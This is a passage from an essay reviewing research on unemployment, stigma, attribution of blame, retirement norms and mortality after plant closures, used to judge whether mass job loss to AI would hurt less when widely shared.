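*Secure income* is a more serious rival explanation. A pension is usually safer than unemployment benefits and doesn't require people to apply for jobs. Hetschko and colleagues reply that the Germans could foresee their pensions, so their prospects didn't suddenly improve when they retired. This only partly resolves the problem, because someone can know that a pension is coming and still worry about money until it arrives.

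In the European study, the men still had no pension after their mental health improved, and Chan and colleagues report that neither government payments nor social activities rose significantly. The result on social activities also counts against the idea that the men felt better because their retired friends were free to spend time with them. Van de Kraats and colleagues tested whether more generous benefits, greater income security or easier socialising explained the improvement, and found no support for any of them. Still, a man of 61 may sleep better knowing he could claim a pension if his savings ran out.

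People with jobs did not become more satisfied when they retired, but this isn't conclusive either. They gained free time and a secure pension but lost a salary and their colleagues, so the gains and losses may have cancelled out, whereas unemployed people who retired had no salary or colleagues to lose.

Finally, the respect that retirees get for having earned their rest may extend to people who were unemployed for the last few years of their careers. The 0.5-point loss that remained among people who had retired from unemployment suggests that how a career ended still matters once people are no longer expected to work.

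People can also be exempt from the norm without having finished a career, as homemakers seem to be. Hetschko and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found the same gain when unemployed people retired in several other European countries, but no significant gain when homemakers did. Perhaps homemakers had nothing to recover because they never felt they were breaking the norm. But they have another role that people recognise, and displaced workers might not have one.

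In the European study, the share of men who had retired rose by about 20 percentage points over the four or five years after early retirement age. Yet a difference of nearly 20 points in unemployment between German states made almost no difference to unemployed men's wellbeing. Having an accepted reason for being out of work may therefore matter more than how many others are out of work. Displaced people would benefit if losing a job to AI became as accepted a reason as being 64, but their large numbers might not protect them if people still suspected them of not trying hard enough.

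Van de Kraats and colleagues point out that when governments require unemployed people to search and train for jobs, they may help some of them find work, but they also reinforce the norm to work for those who can't. If there were hardly any jobs, such requirements would mostly reinforce the norm.

### Men, women and couples

The norm to work has usually been stricter for men, so if it causes much of the harm, unemployment should hurt men more. Chan and colleagues report that it does in many countries. When unemployed Germans retired, men's satisfaction also rose more than women's, according to a conference poster by Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb. In the European study, women's mental health did not improve after early retirement age. In the ten countries it covered, 86% to 93% of men in their early fifties were in the labour force when the surveys began in 2004, compared with 51% to 85% of women.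 Van de Kraats and colleagues predict that the norm will affect later generations of women more, because more of them have had careers.

Chan and colleagues also cite a 2016 German study in which unemployment greatly reduced life satisfaction for both sexes, but living with a partner made the fall larger for men and smaller for women. This makes more sense if men felt they were failing as breadwinners, while women could fall back on a role at home, than if a partner mainly provided company or a second income, which should have helped men too. Money may still explain part of the difference, since a woman's partner was more likely to earn enough for two.

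Near-universal displacement would leave most couples without a breadwinner. That might help men in particular, because a man is less likely to feel he has failed as a breadwinner when almost nobody else is one. Clark found that unemployed people had better mental health when their partners were unemployed too, which gives this some support. According to research that Chan and colleagues cite, couples who retire at the same time also tend to do well, while retiring at different times can cause friction and make marriages less happy. But these couples had usually planned to retire, and a couple who both lost jobs they loved might not do as well.

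### How quickly norms change

Winkelmann sees "little scope" for changing the norm to work. Stutzer and Lalive trace it to Saint Paul, who told the Thessalonians that anyone unwilling to work should not eat. If Protestantism strengthened the norm, as the 82-country study suggests, a religious movement that began in the 16th century still affects how unemployment feels. Because the norm is older than the modern job market, there is little reason to expect it to disappear as soon as that market does. Chan and colleagues expect it to persist for some time, especially if some people keep their jobs.

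Exceptions to the norm can change much faster. According to *Are Retirement Norms Changing?*, a student thesis, many European countries had an "early retirement culture" until the mid-1990s, in which most older employees stopped work before the official retirement age. Then the trend reversed. Governments can also change the exceptions deliberately, by raising the retirement age. Most Belgian men born in 1952 could retire at 60, but those born four years later generally had to wait until 63. If van de Kraats and colleagues are right, such reforms also raise the age at which unemployed men start to feel better.

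Their study suggests that people can benefit within a year or so of becoming exempt from work. But the men were joining a group that already existed. They had grown up knowing that people stop working in their sixties, and had parents and older friends who had done it. Nobody has grown up expecting to be permanently displaced at 35, so if a government declared such people exempt, they and their neighbours might take much longer to believe it.

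Much of the change in the norm to work might come from one generation replacing another. Someone who has spent 20 years believing that adults should earn their living may never stop believing it, whereas a child who has never expected to have a job might not feel that anything is missing. No study of today's unemployed can test this, because nearly all of them grew up expecting to work.

### Who people would compare themselves with

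Even if the norm to work faded, people might still compare themselves with the few who had jobs. If only 5% of adults worked, having a job would be a privilege, and most people can live without privileges, just as few people today feel like failures because they aren't surgeons or film stars. But many displaced people would remember having a job and might envy those who still had one, particularly if it paid far more than a basic income.

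People displaced by AI might not see much of those who still have jobs. Chan and colleagues cite research showing that unemployed people already socialise largely with others who have no job, possibly to avoid stigma. But this gives little reason for optimism. If unemployed people do this and are still miserable, then either having jobless friends doesn't help much or people judge themselves by the standards of wider society.

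*Owners of capital* could be a more painful comparison. The Swiss survey statement was about people who don't live off their own income. A rich shareholder who never works does live off their own income, but someone on a basic income might not. Hetschko and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Chadi, who found a social-norm effect for people living on benefits but not for the unemployed in general. Those on benefits were less satisfied where fewer people around them relied on benefits. This is encouraging if nearly everyone ends up on the same payment. But if a visible minority lived off their own shares in AI companies, owning capital might replace having a job as the mark of a respectable adult. Giving every citizen shares might help more than giving them an equally large benefit, because people could see the dividends as their own income.

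Hetschko and colleagues note that people also judge their lives partly against their own past achievements, and that comparison would remain even if their neighbours were jobless too. Their later review cites a study in which people who had retired but wanted to go back to work lost about 0.5 points of life satisfaction on retiring. A displaced architect might likewise keep comparing her life with her former career. This would hurt the first generation most, because their children would have no careers to look back on.

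People in other countries would probably matter less, at least for stigma. In Switzerland, attitudes in people's own communities seemed to matter, especially in small communities where neighbours could easily talk to each other. A displaced worker in Lyon is unlikely to feel judged by office workers in Lagos, though she might feel differently if her brother had moved there and found a job.

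## Whether it matters who is blamed for the job loss

Balwit expects shared job loss to feel less like a personal failing, but whether it does depends on how people explain the loss to themselves and each other. Someone who doesn't blame herself can still suffer if her neighbours think she should have tried harder.

Psychologists study these judgements with *attribution theory*, which covers how people explain events and how their explanations affect what they feel and do. The theory classifies causes by *locus* (whether the cause lies inside or outside the person), *controllability* (whether the person could have changed it) and *stability* (whether it is likely to last). *Psychological Distress, Causal Attributions, and Coping* (Mclean, Strongman and Neha, 2007) applied these three dimensions to students imagining that they had failed an exam.

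| Explanation for losing a job | Inside or outside the person? | Could they have changed it? | Will it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I stopped making an effort" | Inside | Yes | Not necessarily |
| "I'm not clever enough for this work" | Inside | No | Yes |
| "There was a recession" | Outside | No | Probably not |
| "AI does my job better than anyone could" | Outside | No | Yes |

In the theory, locus mainly affects self-respect and stability mainly affects hope. Someone who loses a job in a recession can keep both, while someone who loses a job to AI can keep her self-respect but has less reason to hope for similar work. Controllability matters most for how other people react, because they tend to pity someone who couldn't have avoided a misfortune and resent someone who could.

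### What jobless people think of themselves

The sociologist Ofer Sharone interviewed 57 job seekers around San Francisco in 2005 and 48 around Tel Aviv in 2006, all white-collar workers aged 30 to 60. Both groups blamed the loss of their jobs on things like outsourcing or the economy, Sharone (2013) reports in *Why Do Unemployed Americans Blame Themselves While Israelis Blame the System?*.

When the search for a new job went badly, almost all the Israelis blamed the hiring system, while most of the Americans came to feel that something was wrong with themselves. One American, a 39-year-old research scientist, said that being unemployed was out of his hands but that "finding a job is in my hands".

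Sharone thinks the difference comes from how employers hire. Israeli employers mostly used staffing agencies, which checked applicants against a list of skills and sent those who passed to day-long tests. Of the 48 Israelis, 44 had taken such tests. Applicants could do little about a checklist except send more applications. The Americans concentrated on networking and interviews, where they thought success depended on personal chemistry. They believed they could create it by presenting themselves well, so each rejection seemed like their own failure. Sharone argues that people blame themselves when an outcome is uncertain and they think their own actions largely decide it.

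If he is right, self-blame depends on having jobs to apply for. Under near-universal displacement, hardly anyone would be interviewed and rejected. But if AI displaced only a third of workers, many of them would compete for the remaining jobs, and those who kept getting rejected might blame themselves even if they knew why they had lost their old job.

Self-blame can persist even when many other people are out of work. Sharone cites a 2011 American survey, taken when unemployment was unusually high, in which most unemployed people reported embarrassment or shame. He interviewed more job seekers in 2011 and 2012, and wrote in Fortune (2014) that many of the Americans he had met over the years felt "flawed". The laid-off university worker who wrote for Jacobin had read a lot of Marxist literature and understood the economic causes of the layoff, but still lay awake going over past mistakes.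 This usually happened after a round of interviews had ended in rejection, which is when Sharone's theory predicts self-blame.

The two cities differ in many ways besides hiring, which limits the comparison. Sharone considers several rival explanations. The US had lower unemployment, which might have made failure look more personal, but the difference in blame persisted among people in occupations with equal unemployment rates. American culture is individualistic, but Israeli officials were also telling the unemployed to take responsibility for themselves. These replies are reasonable, but they can't rule out culture as an explanation. Sharone also recruited about half of his interviewees at support groups, whose members may think about their search differently from other job seekers.

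Sharone also did not measure whether blaming the system made people happier. The Israelis called the screening interviews humiliating, and many described *choser onim*, a feeling of being at a loss. He told MIT News that job seekers in both countries become demoralised, "but at different rates".

Blaming outside causes may help people find work. For *Reasons given for being unemployed and the job search progress*, Hesketh and Shouksmith (1982) interviewed 82 registered unemployed people and followed up 51 of them a month later. Those who had blamed a lack of jobs for their unemployment, but credited their own effort for past successes, were more likely to have found work. This could be because their outlook helped them search, or because people with better prospects find it easier to think well of themselves. Either way, being better at finding jobs would not help displaced people if there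 were none.

If self-blame causes much of the harm, dismissals should hurt more than plant closures, but the study in the World Database of Happiness found that closures hurt more. This counts against the view that near-universal displacement would hurt less, though the two groups may differ in other ways. Someone about to be dismissed may already be unhappy, so their wellbeing has less room to fall. A closure can also put hundreds of people with similar skills into the same local job market at once.

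Researchers can't randomly decide who gets fired and who loses a job in a closure, so the effect of blame is hard to isolate even in studies that follow people over time. But they can randomly vary the reason a fictional applicant gives for being out of work.

### What other people think of them

As part of the five studies in *The Role of Psychological Stigmatization in Unemployment Discrimination*, Norlander, Ho and colleagues (2020) asked students, people recruited online and hiring managers to rate CVs that were identical except for whether the applicant had a job and, if not, why. The raters thought unemployed applicants were less competent than employed ones and, according to *Addressing long-term U.S. unemployment requires confronting the stigma against the unemployed* (Norlander, 2020), less warm, trustworthy and sincere.

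*The Stigma of Unemployment*, an earlier paper from the same project, found that telling people an applicant had been laid off did not reduce the stigma, even though workers can't usually control layoffs. The stigma went away only when the researchers said that the employer had gone bankrupt. Their explanation is that people tend to attribute whatever happens to someone to that person's character. People can still do this after a layoff, because the employer chose whom to keep.

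Some suspicion of laid-off workers could be reasonable. Suppose 10 of a company's 100 workers are bad at their jobs. If the company lays off 20 people, starting with the worst, half of those laid off are bad workers. If it goes bankrupt, everyone loses their job, and only a tenth of them are bad workers.

But that can't be the whole explanation. Norlander and colleagues found that people judged formerly unemployed workers more harshly even after the workers had started new jobs and the researchers had accounted for their performance. In the fifth study, the researchers sent fictional CVs to real employers, who discriminated against applicants unemployed for only a month, too little time for their skills to have faded much.

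The same reasoning applies to AI. If a company uses AI to replace 20 of its 100 workers, outsiders may wonder why it chose those 20. If AI replaces all 100, or everyone in an occupation, outsiders have much less reason to suspect that any one worker was at fault. Near-universal displacement would therefore look more like a bankruptcy than a layoff. But people who lost their jobs early might face the same suspicion as laid-off workers do now.

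Because the researchers assigned the reasons at random, their experiments can show that the explanation caused the difference in judgements, but not how much those judgements hurt unemployed people. Discrimination in hiring would also matter less if employers hired hardly anyone, though people who seem cold and insincere may lose friends as well as job offers.

Having been unemployed doesn't necessarily make people more sympathetic. Nir, an Israeli in Sharone's study who had just found a job after a five-month search, called unemployed people "a little spoiled" and thought anyone with initiative could find some kind of work. He might have been kinder if there had been no work to find. But the University of Ottawa's *COVID-19 unemployment stigma is real and could threaten future job prospects* reports that even the pandemic, an obvious outside cause, did not fully protect people from stigma.

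Unemployed people may also suffer from expecting stigma, even if nobody has expressed it. O'Donnell, Corrigan and Gallagher (2015), in *The impact of anticipated stigma on psychological and physical health problems*, asked 48 unemployed people in a small Irish city how likely they were to face nine kinds of bad treatment, such as less respect, if others knew they had no job. Those who expected more stigma were much more distressed (a correlation of 0.63). They also had more physical symptoms such as headaches (0.42), apparently because they were more distressed.

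Expected stigma statistically accounted for a large share of the differences in distress (40%), but the sample was tiny and participants answered only once. Depression can make people expect rejection, so the distress may have come first. Most participants also didn't expect terrible treatment. Their average score for expected stigma was about 21 on a scale from 9 to 45.

A larger German survey shows a similar pattern. *The social stigma of unemployment* (Krug, Drasch and Jungbauer-Gans, 2019) found that unemployed people who were more conscious of stigma had lower wellbeing and worse health. They were more pessimistic about finding a job but searched harder for one, without improving their chances. Their pessimism may have been realistic, since in another German survey cited in the paper, only 14% of firms would fill a vacancy with an unemployed applicant regardless of how long that person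 had been out of work.

If expected stigma does cause distress, displaced people could still be distressed after others stopped looking down on them, unless they believed that others had stopped.

### Losing a job to a machine

In 2019, Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni published research on whether people would rather lose their job to a robot or to another person. They ran 11 scenario studies and surveys with about 2,000 people in Europe and North America (Technical University of Munich, *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people*, 2019). The participants included students, people from online labour markets, working managers and people who had recently lost their jobs (McClear, *Most workers would rather lose their jobs to a robot than this*, 2019).

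Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019) describes the basic experiment, in which a company that needed to cut costs could replace its workers with either new employees or robots. The researchers randomly assigned participants to imagine either watching this happen to others or losing their own job. *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019) reports that 67% of the observers preferred human replacements, compared with 40% of those who imagined losing their own job.

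When participants imagined losing their own job, they felt less sad, angry and frustrated about being replaced by a robot than by a person, and found it less threatening to their identity. Granulo and colleagues attribute this to people comparing themselves less with machines, whereas losing your job to another person suggests that they are better than you.

The same people, however, saw machines as the greater threat to their long-term economic prospects. According to Rotterdam School of Management, people realise that a robot's advantage over them may be permanent, which would make their skills obsolete. In terms of attribution theory, the cause was external, which protected their self-respect, but also stable, which made them fear for their future. Boston University reports that the threat to self-worth had the stronger effect on their choices.

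These results are mildly encouraging for the optimists. A guaranteed income should remove much of displaced people's worry about their economic future, and they would still have the advantage of not having lost out to another person. In a survey of 296 manufacturing workers described by Big Think, a third expected technology to replace them soon. Those workers also preferred robots to human replacements, so the preference isn't limited to people who consider their jobs safe.

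But a preference between two ways of losing a job doesn't show how much either would hurt. Like the workers in Jacobs' survey, the participants also mostly judged imaginary situations. The Technical University of Munich reports that the effects also appeared among people who had recently become unemployed, which makes the reliance on imaginary situations slightly less of a problem.

Losing a job to another person also doesn't represent ordinary unemployment well. When a company closes or cuts staff in a recession, nobody takes over the jobs, so the workers don't have a more successful replacement to envy. They already avoid much of the humiliation that Granulo's participants avoided when the replacement was a robot, so the benefit of being displaced by AI instead may be much smaller than the experiments suggest.

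Machines have also changed since 2019, when a factory worker may have had little reason to compare herself with a robot arm. A lawyer in 2026 can read an AI's draft next to her own. If people come to see AI as a rival with recognisable talents, losing a job to it might feel more like losing one to a person.

On the other hand, Granulo and colleagues found that being replaced by another worker was also less threatening if that worker relied on technology such as AI. Many people may lose their jobs this way before AI can do whole jobs by itself, because a company can keep one employee who uses AI and let several others go.

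### Would AI displacement be blameless?

Until AI outperformed everyone, many displaced workers would probably hear that they should have learned to use it or moved into a safer occupation.

Even well-meant help could encourage people to blame themselves. Granulo and colleagues recommend retraining workers in skills that are hard to automate, and Fuchs says people replaced by robots need this more than help with their self-esteem. That advice is sensible while there are jobs to retrain for, but it also makes unemployment seem like something people can control. The Americans Sharone studied blamed themselves because they thought they could control whether they found a job. Suppose a translator loses her job to AI, retrains as a bookkeeper, and then loses that job to AI too. She could blame AI both times, or blame herself for choosing the wrong course.

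AI could also reduce self-blame by making the job search more impersonal. The Jacobin writer says employers use AI to screen cover letters, and applicants commonly send hundreds of applications without hearing back. If software makes more of the decisions, searching for a job in America could become more like searching in Israel, where applicants felt that nobody had really looked at them. This might reduce American applicants' shame without making the search less miserable.

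*Contextualized attribution* (Pultz, Teasdale and Christensen) describes how young unemployed people blame both themselves and the system. Workers displaced by AI would have plenty of others to blame, because managers decide to replace their staff with AI and governments decide how much to help, whereas nobody decides to have a recession. Even a displaced worker who feels no shame could still be furious with managers and the government.

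That anger might be useful. In his dissertation, *Blame games*, Sharone (2009) argues that the Israeli job search makes people angry at the system and encourages them to act together to change it. The Jacobin writer argues that self-blame stops unemployed Americans from organising to demand better benefits. If angry people won a secure income, they might end up much better off than if they had blamed themselves. But Fuchs suspects that employee representatives will resist automation less than they resist outsourcing. If so, losing jobs to machines could leave workers with less shame but no more bargaining power.

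Even justified anger is unpleasant to live with. Sharone cites a 1986 study in which unemployment had no effect on the self-esteem of Israeli white-collar workers, but people can think well of themselves and still be miserable. Oren, a 35-year-old Israeli engineer, told Sharone that employment tests left him "boiling with anger". He thought the tests were idiotic and didn't think there was anything wrong with him, but he still felt he was facing a wall he couldn't get over.

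## Deaths after plant closures and mass layoffs

In Denmark and the Netherlands, men were more than 80% more likely to die in the first year after their workplace closed than similar men who kept their jobs. Workers whose workplace closes have a good explanation for losing their jobs and plenty of colleagues in the same position, so they should cope fairly well if self-blame and isolation cause most of the harm from unemployment.

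Researchers, however, mostly study closures because poor health can cause unemployment as well as result from it. A heavy drinker who loses his job and dies of liver disease two years later might have died just as soon if he had stayed in work. But an employer that closes a whole plant dismisses heavy drinkers and teetotallers alike. A *plant-closure study* compares people who worked at such a plant with similar people whose workplaces stayed open, so health is much less likely to explain who lost a job.

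Some bias can remain because failing companies may have sicker workers to begin with, and people who can easily find another job may leave before the closure. Studies of *mass layoffs*, in which a company cuts many jobs but survives, are also open to bias because managers choose whom to keep.

### Long-serving workers in Pennsylvania

*Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) matched the earnings records of men in Pennsylvania with federal death records for 1980 to 2006. It covered men who had worked mainly for one employer from 1974 to 1979, at firms with at least 50 workers. A man counted as displaced if he left between 1980 and 1986 and, a year later, his old firm's workforce was at least 30% below its peak. The sample had 7,256 displaced men and 14,317 others.

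In the years just after they lost their jobs, the displaced men's death rate was 50% to 100% higher than it would otherwise have been. After 20 years, it was still 10% to 15% higher. If that increase lasted for the rest of their lives, a man who lost his job at 40 would die 1.0 to 1.5 years earlier on average. Men who lost their jobs in their sixties had almost no long-run increase in their death rate. Sullivan and von Wachter point out that older men could soon draw pensions and use Medicare, the public health insurance for Americans over 65. Other people would also soon have stopped expecting them to work.

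The percentages sound more alarming than the number of deaths, because few men of working age die in any given year. Between 1987 and 1993, 3.7 out of every 1,000 men in the comparison group died each year, against 5.2 out of every 1,000 displaced men. That is a difference of 40%, but it amounts to about 10 extra deaths per 1,000 men over seven years. Between 2000 and 2006, when the men were older, the annual rates were 10.3 and 11.9. The difference was now only 16%, yet the number of extra deaths was slightly *higher* than before. (These are raw rates, which do not adjust for other differences between the two groups.)

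Managers might have laid off their least healthy workers, which would make job loss look more dangerous than it was. To check this, Sullivan and von Wachter compared everyone at the shrinking firms, including those who kept their jobs, with workers at stable firms. The results were similar after they adjusted for the share of workers who had been displaced. Most of the firms also had unions or seniority rules, which limited managers' choice of whom to lay off.

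Lost earnings seem to explain much of the long-run increase in the death rate. In the year after losing their jobs, displaced men earned about 40% less than they otherwise would have, and after 11 years they still earned about 15% less. Among all the men in the data, those who earned 10% less had a death rate about 5% higher. A lasting earnings loss of 15% to 20% would therefore raise the death rate by 7.5% to 10%, which is half to three quarters of the long-run effect. Less stable earnings could account for perhaps another fifth. When Sullivan and von Wachter adjusted for how far each man's earnings had fallen, displacement no longer had a significant effect on the death rate.

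But a man who became depressed after losing his job might both earn less and die sooner, even if the lower earnings did him no harm. Sullivan and von Wachter therefore also compared *groups* of men whose earnings losses could be predicted from things like age and industry. The groups that lost more money still had more deaths, but in most comparisons the relationship was 40% to 50% weaker than among individuals. Sullivan and von Wachter do not claim to have proved that lower earnings caused the deaths.

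One of their minor results suggests that time away from work doesn't have to be unhealthy, which is encouraging for the optimists. Among men with the same average earnings and earnings stability, each extra quarter without work between 1974 and 1979 was associated with a later death rate about 9% lower. However, these men were only away temporarily and had a job to go back to.

### Closures in Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands

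The largest closure study comes from Denmark. *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation* (Browning and Heinesen, 2011) followed 33,070 men aged 20 to 60 whose private-sector workplaces closed between 1986 and 2002. It compared them with men at stable workplaces, giving more weight to those who most resembled the displaced men in characteristics such as age, pay, education and past hospital stays.

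Their estimates imply the following numbers of deaths among 10,000 such men:

| Time since the year before the closure | Deaths if the plants had stayed open | Deaths after closures | Increase in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 | 36 | 84% |
| 4 years | 101 | 137 | 36% |
| 10 years | 342 | 402 | 17% |
| 20 years | 1,056 | 1,167 | 10% |

The 84% increase in the first year amounts to fewer than 2 extra deaths per 1,000 men. But the total number of extra deaths rose from 36 after four years to 111 after twenty. If the closures had only hastened the deaths of men who were about to die anyway, the total would have shrunk over time.

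Of the 36 extra deaths in the first four years, heart attacks and strokes caused 12, alcohol-related diseases 5 and suicide 5. The suicide rate was about four times normal in the first year, but this estimate rests on only 15 suicides among the displaced men. Closures had no clear effect on deaths from cancer. Deaths from heart attacks and strokes more than doubled in the first year, but hospital admissions for them hardly rose. Browning and Heinesen suggest that stress mainly affected men who would have needed hospital treatment anyway, and made their illness more serious.

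Most of the displaced men found a new job immediately. The closures raised the share who were unemployed at some point in the first year by only 19 percentage points. If all the extra deaths that year had been among that 19%, their risk of dying would have been more than five times as high as normal. The real figure is presumably lower, since the shock of a closure or a move to a worse job could also harm people who stayed in work. Still, the average increase in risk among everyone who lost a job may understate the increase for those who couldn't find another.

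Eliason and Storrie's *Does Job Loss Shorten Life?* (2009) covers every workplace that closed in Sweden in 1987 and 1988. Men who lost their jobs were 44% more likely to die over the next four years, mainly because of suicide and alcohol. There was no increase among women, and none among men after the first four years. According to Browning and Heinesen, Eliason and Storrie later found that closures roughly doubled men's hospital admissions for alcohol-related diseases over 12 years.

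*Job Loss, Firm-Level Heterogeneity and Mortality* (Bloemen, Hochguertel and Zweerink, 2015) studied Dutch men aged 45 to 59 who had been with their firm for at least five years when it closed between 2003 and 2005. Closure raised their chance of dying within five years from about 1.8% to 2.4%, an increase of 34%, or 6 extra deaths per 1,000 men. Strokes and smoking-related cancers caused many of the extra deaths. Deaths from accidents and other external causes apart from suicide fell, perhaps because the men no longer faced the dangers of working and commuting.

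The Dutch data also show that closures are an imperfect natural experiment. Workers at firms that later closed already had higher death rates than workers at other firms in the four years before the closure. Bloemen and colleagues adjusted for this and for other differences between firms' workforces, which lowered their estimate from 0.83 to 0.60 percentage points. If the Danish estimates were too high by the same proportion, the true increase over four years would be about 26%, not 36%. This bias may not exist everywhere, though. In Pennsylvania, the estimate did not shrink when Sullivan and von Wachter compared men within the same firm.

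### Why the increase is larger in some countries

| Study | Who lost their jobs | Increase in deaths soon afterwards | Increase later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and von Wachter, Pennsylvania | Long-serving men, mass layoffs | 50–100% in the first years | 10–15% a year after 20 years |
| Browning and Heinesen, Denmark | Men aged 20–60, closures | 84% in year 1, 36% over 4 years | 7% a year in years 16–20 |
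| Eliason and Storrie, Sweden | Men, closures | 44% over 4 years | None after 4 years |
| Bloemen and colleagues, Netherlands | Men aged 45–59, closures | 86% in year 1, 34% over 5 years | Not studied |

The long-run increase in mortality was about twice as large in Pennsylvania as in Denmark. Browning and Heinesen find this unsurprising because Danish workers lost much less money and had public health insurance. Displaced Danes earned 13% less in the year of the closure and 8.5% less after ten years. The Pennsylvania men had also spent at least six years with one employer and lost their jobs during a severe recession, whereas many of the Danes had been at their plant for only a year or two.

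The contrast is similar for depression. In Chan and colleagues' comparison, closures increased it far more among Americans than among Europeans. Together with the long-run death rates, this suggests that a good safety net prevents much of the lasting harm.

Income support doesn't seem to prevent the deaths that come soon after a closure. In the first year, the percentage increases in deaths in Denmark and the Netherlands were about as large as those in Pennsylvania, although workers there had far less reason to worry about money than the Pennsylvanians. Dutch unemployment benefits replaced 70% of a worker's final wage, for up to five years in some cases, and many workers also received severance pay. Bloemen and colleagues therefore doubt that lost income explains much of their result. They think stress and unhealthier habits, such as smoking, are more likely causes.

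The first-year figures are imprecise because they depend on few deaths. The Danish increase of 84%, for example, could be anywhere from 44% to 134%. Even so, these deaths are a problem for the view that a basic income would remove nearly all the harm. A 50-year-old Dutch worker with five years of benefits ahead of him was not poor, but he may have doubted that he would ever find a similar job. He also couldn't know whether he would be all right once the benefits ran out, so an income guaranteed for life might have reassured him more.

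### Losing a job together with colleagues

All these studies compare people who lost their jobs with people who kept them. They show that job loss does harm even when colleagues share the experience, but they don't show whether sharing it reduces the harm. To find out, researchers need to compare people who lost their jobs in closures with people whose employers dismissed them individually.

Two comparisons seem to favour the optimists. Bloemen and colleagues describe a 2014 study of older Americans in which layoffs raised the risk of death by 9.4% in the long run, while closures had no effect. The study was too small to measure deaths directly, so the researchers estimated them from blood tests and other signs of disease. *A Systematic Review on Health Resilience to Economic Crises* reports that in Finland in the early 1990s, mortality was lower among people from workplaces that had closed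 or shrunk substantially than among those from workplaces of a stable size.

Poor health could explain both results even if losing a job alongside colleagues gave no comfort. When a company dismisses one person from an otherwise stable workforce, the reason is sometimes that the person is ill or drinks too much. People who lose their jobs in a closure are healthier on average, so fewer of them would die in any case. *The association between unemployment and mortality* (2020), a later study of 275,738 Finns, compares unemployed people from stable, shrinking and closed workplaces because health has less influence on who loses a job when a workplace shrinks severely.

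In the Dutch study, Bloemen and colleagues found no effect on deaths when they counted only closures caused by bankruptcy. If lost income explained the extra deaths, these closures should have had a larger effect, because workers at bankrupt firms usually received no severance pay. The result fits better with the experiments in which people stopped looking down on an unemployed applicant only if the employer had gone bankrupt. But only 232 men in the study died after any kind of closure, and fewer still must have worked for bankrupt firms, so the missing effect could easily be due to chance.

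Workers who lose their jobs in a plant closure may not blame themselves, but most of their friends and neighbours usually still have jobs. Comparing places and periods with different unemployment rates comes closer to testing what happens when unemployment is widespread in a community.

### Where and when unemployment is high

Browning and Heinesen split their Danish sample by whether local unemployment was above 9% in the year of the closure. In the first year, the risk of death rose by 152% in the high-unemployment areas and by 36% elsewhere. Over four years, the increases were 58% and 19%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if losing a job were less deadly when many other people nearby were also unemployed.

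Displaced men themselves died at a higher rate in high-unemployment areas than elsewhere, whereas the narrower satisfaction gap in Germany came largely from changes among people with jobs. In the first year, 42 per 10,000 died in high-unemployment areas, against 31 elsewhere, although the expected rates based on their comparison groups were 17 and 23. Most of the difference came from heart disease and other circulatory diseases. Browning and Heinesen's explanation, that the risk of lower pay in the next job adds to the stress, is a version of the prospect effect.

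High unemployment may have affected the timing of the extra deaths more than their number. After 20 years, there had been about 120 extra deaths per 10,000 men in high-unemployment areas and 117 elsewhere. This still counts against the view that job loss does less harm when it is widespread, which would predict fewer extra deaths in high-unemployment areas.

Studies from many countries suggest that high national unemployment makes little difference to unemployed people's extra risk of death. Roelfs, Shor and colleagues (2015), in *Misery loves company?*, combined 62 estimates from 36 studies in 15 countries. On average, unemployed people were 62% more likely to die during a study than the people they were compared with, who nearly always had jobs. Roelfs and colleagues tested whether this gap was smaller when national unemployment was high, using six measures that included the unemployment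 rate, its change since the previous year and its distance from the country's long-run average. None had a statistically significant effect.

In the most precise estimate, the relative risk was about 1% higher for each extra percentage point in the unemployment rate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimate for a recent rise in unemployment was much less precise. Taken literally, it means a five-point jump reduces the relative risk by about a quarter, but this could also be due to chance. So the analysis provides no evidence that high unemployment lowers the relative risk, but it can't rule out that a sudden shock shared by many people does.

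Roelfs and colleagues also had little data on extreme unemployment. The national rate was below 10% for 51 of the 62 estimates and above 15% for only five. These rates are from the year each study began, although most studies then followed people for more than five years. In many studies, poor health may also have caused the unemployment. Studies that adjusted for habits such as smoking and drinking found relative risks about a third lower than those that did not. Some of that difference may be a real effect of unemployment, though, since losing a job can make people smoke or drink more.

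### Why the gap shrank in Finland

The optimists' best evidence comes from Finland, where unemployment soared in the early 1990s. *Excess mortality of unemployed men and women* (Martikainen and Valkonen, 1996) found that the link between unemployment and death weakened as the unemployment rate climbed. *Are some populations resilient to recessions?* (Avendano, Moustgaard and Martikainen, 2016) compared the recession with the recovery. Between 1989 and 1996, men who had become unemployed the year before were 2.1 times as likely to die as men who had stayed in work. Between 1997 and 2007, when jobs were easier to find, they were 2.5 times as likely. For women, the figures were 1.5 and 1.7.

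As in the regional studies of wellbeing, a change in who becomes unemployed could explain this. In a hypothetical workforce, 2 of every 1,000 healthy workers and 10 of every 1,000 ill workers die each year, and job loss always raises a person's risk of death by half. If 5% of people with jobs are ill, 2.4 per 1,000 of them die each year.

| | Ordinary year | Recession |
|---|---|---|
| Share of job losers who were already ill | 30% | 10% |
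| Deaths per 1,000 if they had kept their jobs | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Deaths per 1,000 after losing them | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| Risk relative to people with jobs | 2.75 times | 1.75 times |

The relative risk falls by more than a third, although losing a job is exactly as dangerous as before.

Another Finnish study by Martikainen and colleagues, published in 2007, can be used to check this explanation. Employers that cut most of their jobs can't dismiss only the ill, so if the explanation is right, the recession shouldn't have changed the apparent danger of unemployment among their former workers. *A Systematic Review on Health Resilience to Economic Crises* reports that the excess of deaths among the unemployed in general was smaller in 1994 than in 1989, but that the recession made no difference for people whose workplaces had shed large numbers of staff. One would expect this if health explained the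 change, but not if unemployed Finns were comforting each other.

Another study of people who lost their jobs during the same recession supports this. In *Causally-informative analyses of the effect of job displacement*, Zellers, Azzi and colleagues (2024) followed 590,823 private-sector workers in Finland, of whom 19% lost a job between 1990 and 1994 because their workplace closed or cut at least half its staff. The displaced workers had a 17% higher risk of death by 2000 and a 9% higher risk by 2020. These increases are almost the same as the Danish ones over ten and twenty years, although unemployment was far higher in Finland for much of the period. However, the increase for Finnish men alone may have been larger than for Danish men, because 39% of the displaced Finns were women, and job loss has usually raised women's risk of death less than men's.

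One in five secure workers lost their jobs within five years. Those who did had many more people around them in the same position than most unemployed people have, but this did not noticeably protect them from a higher risk of death.

### How total deaths can fall in a recession

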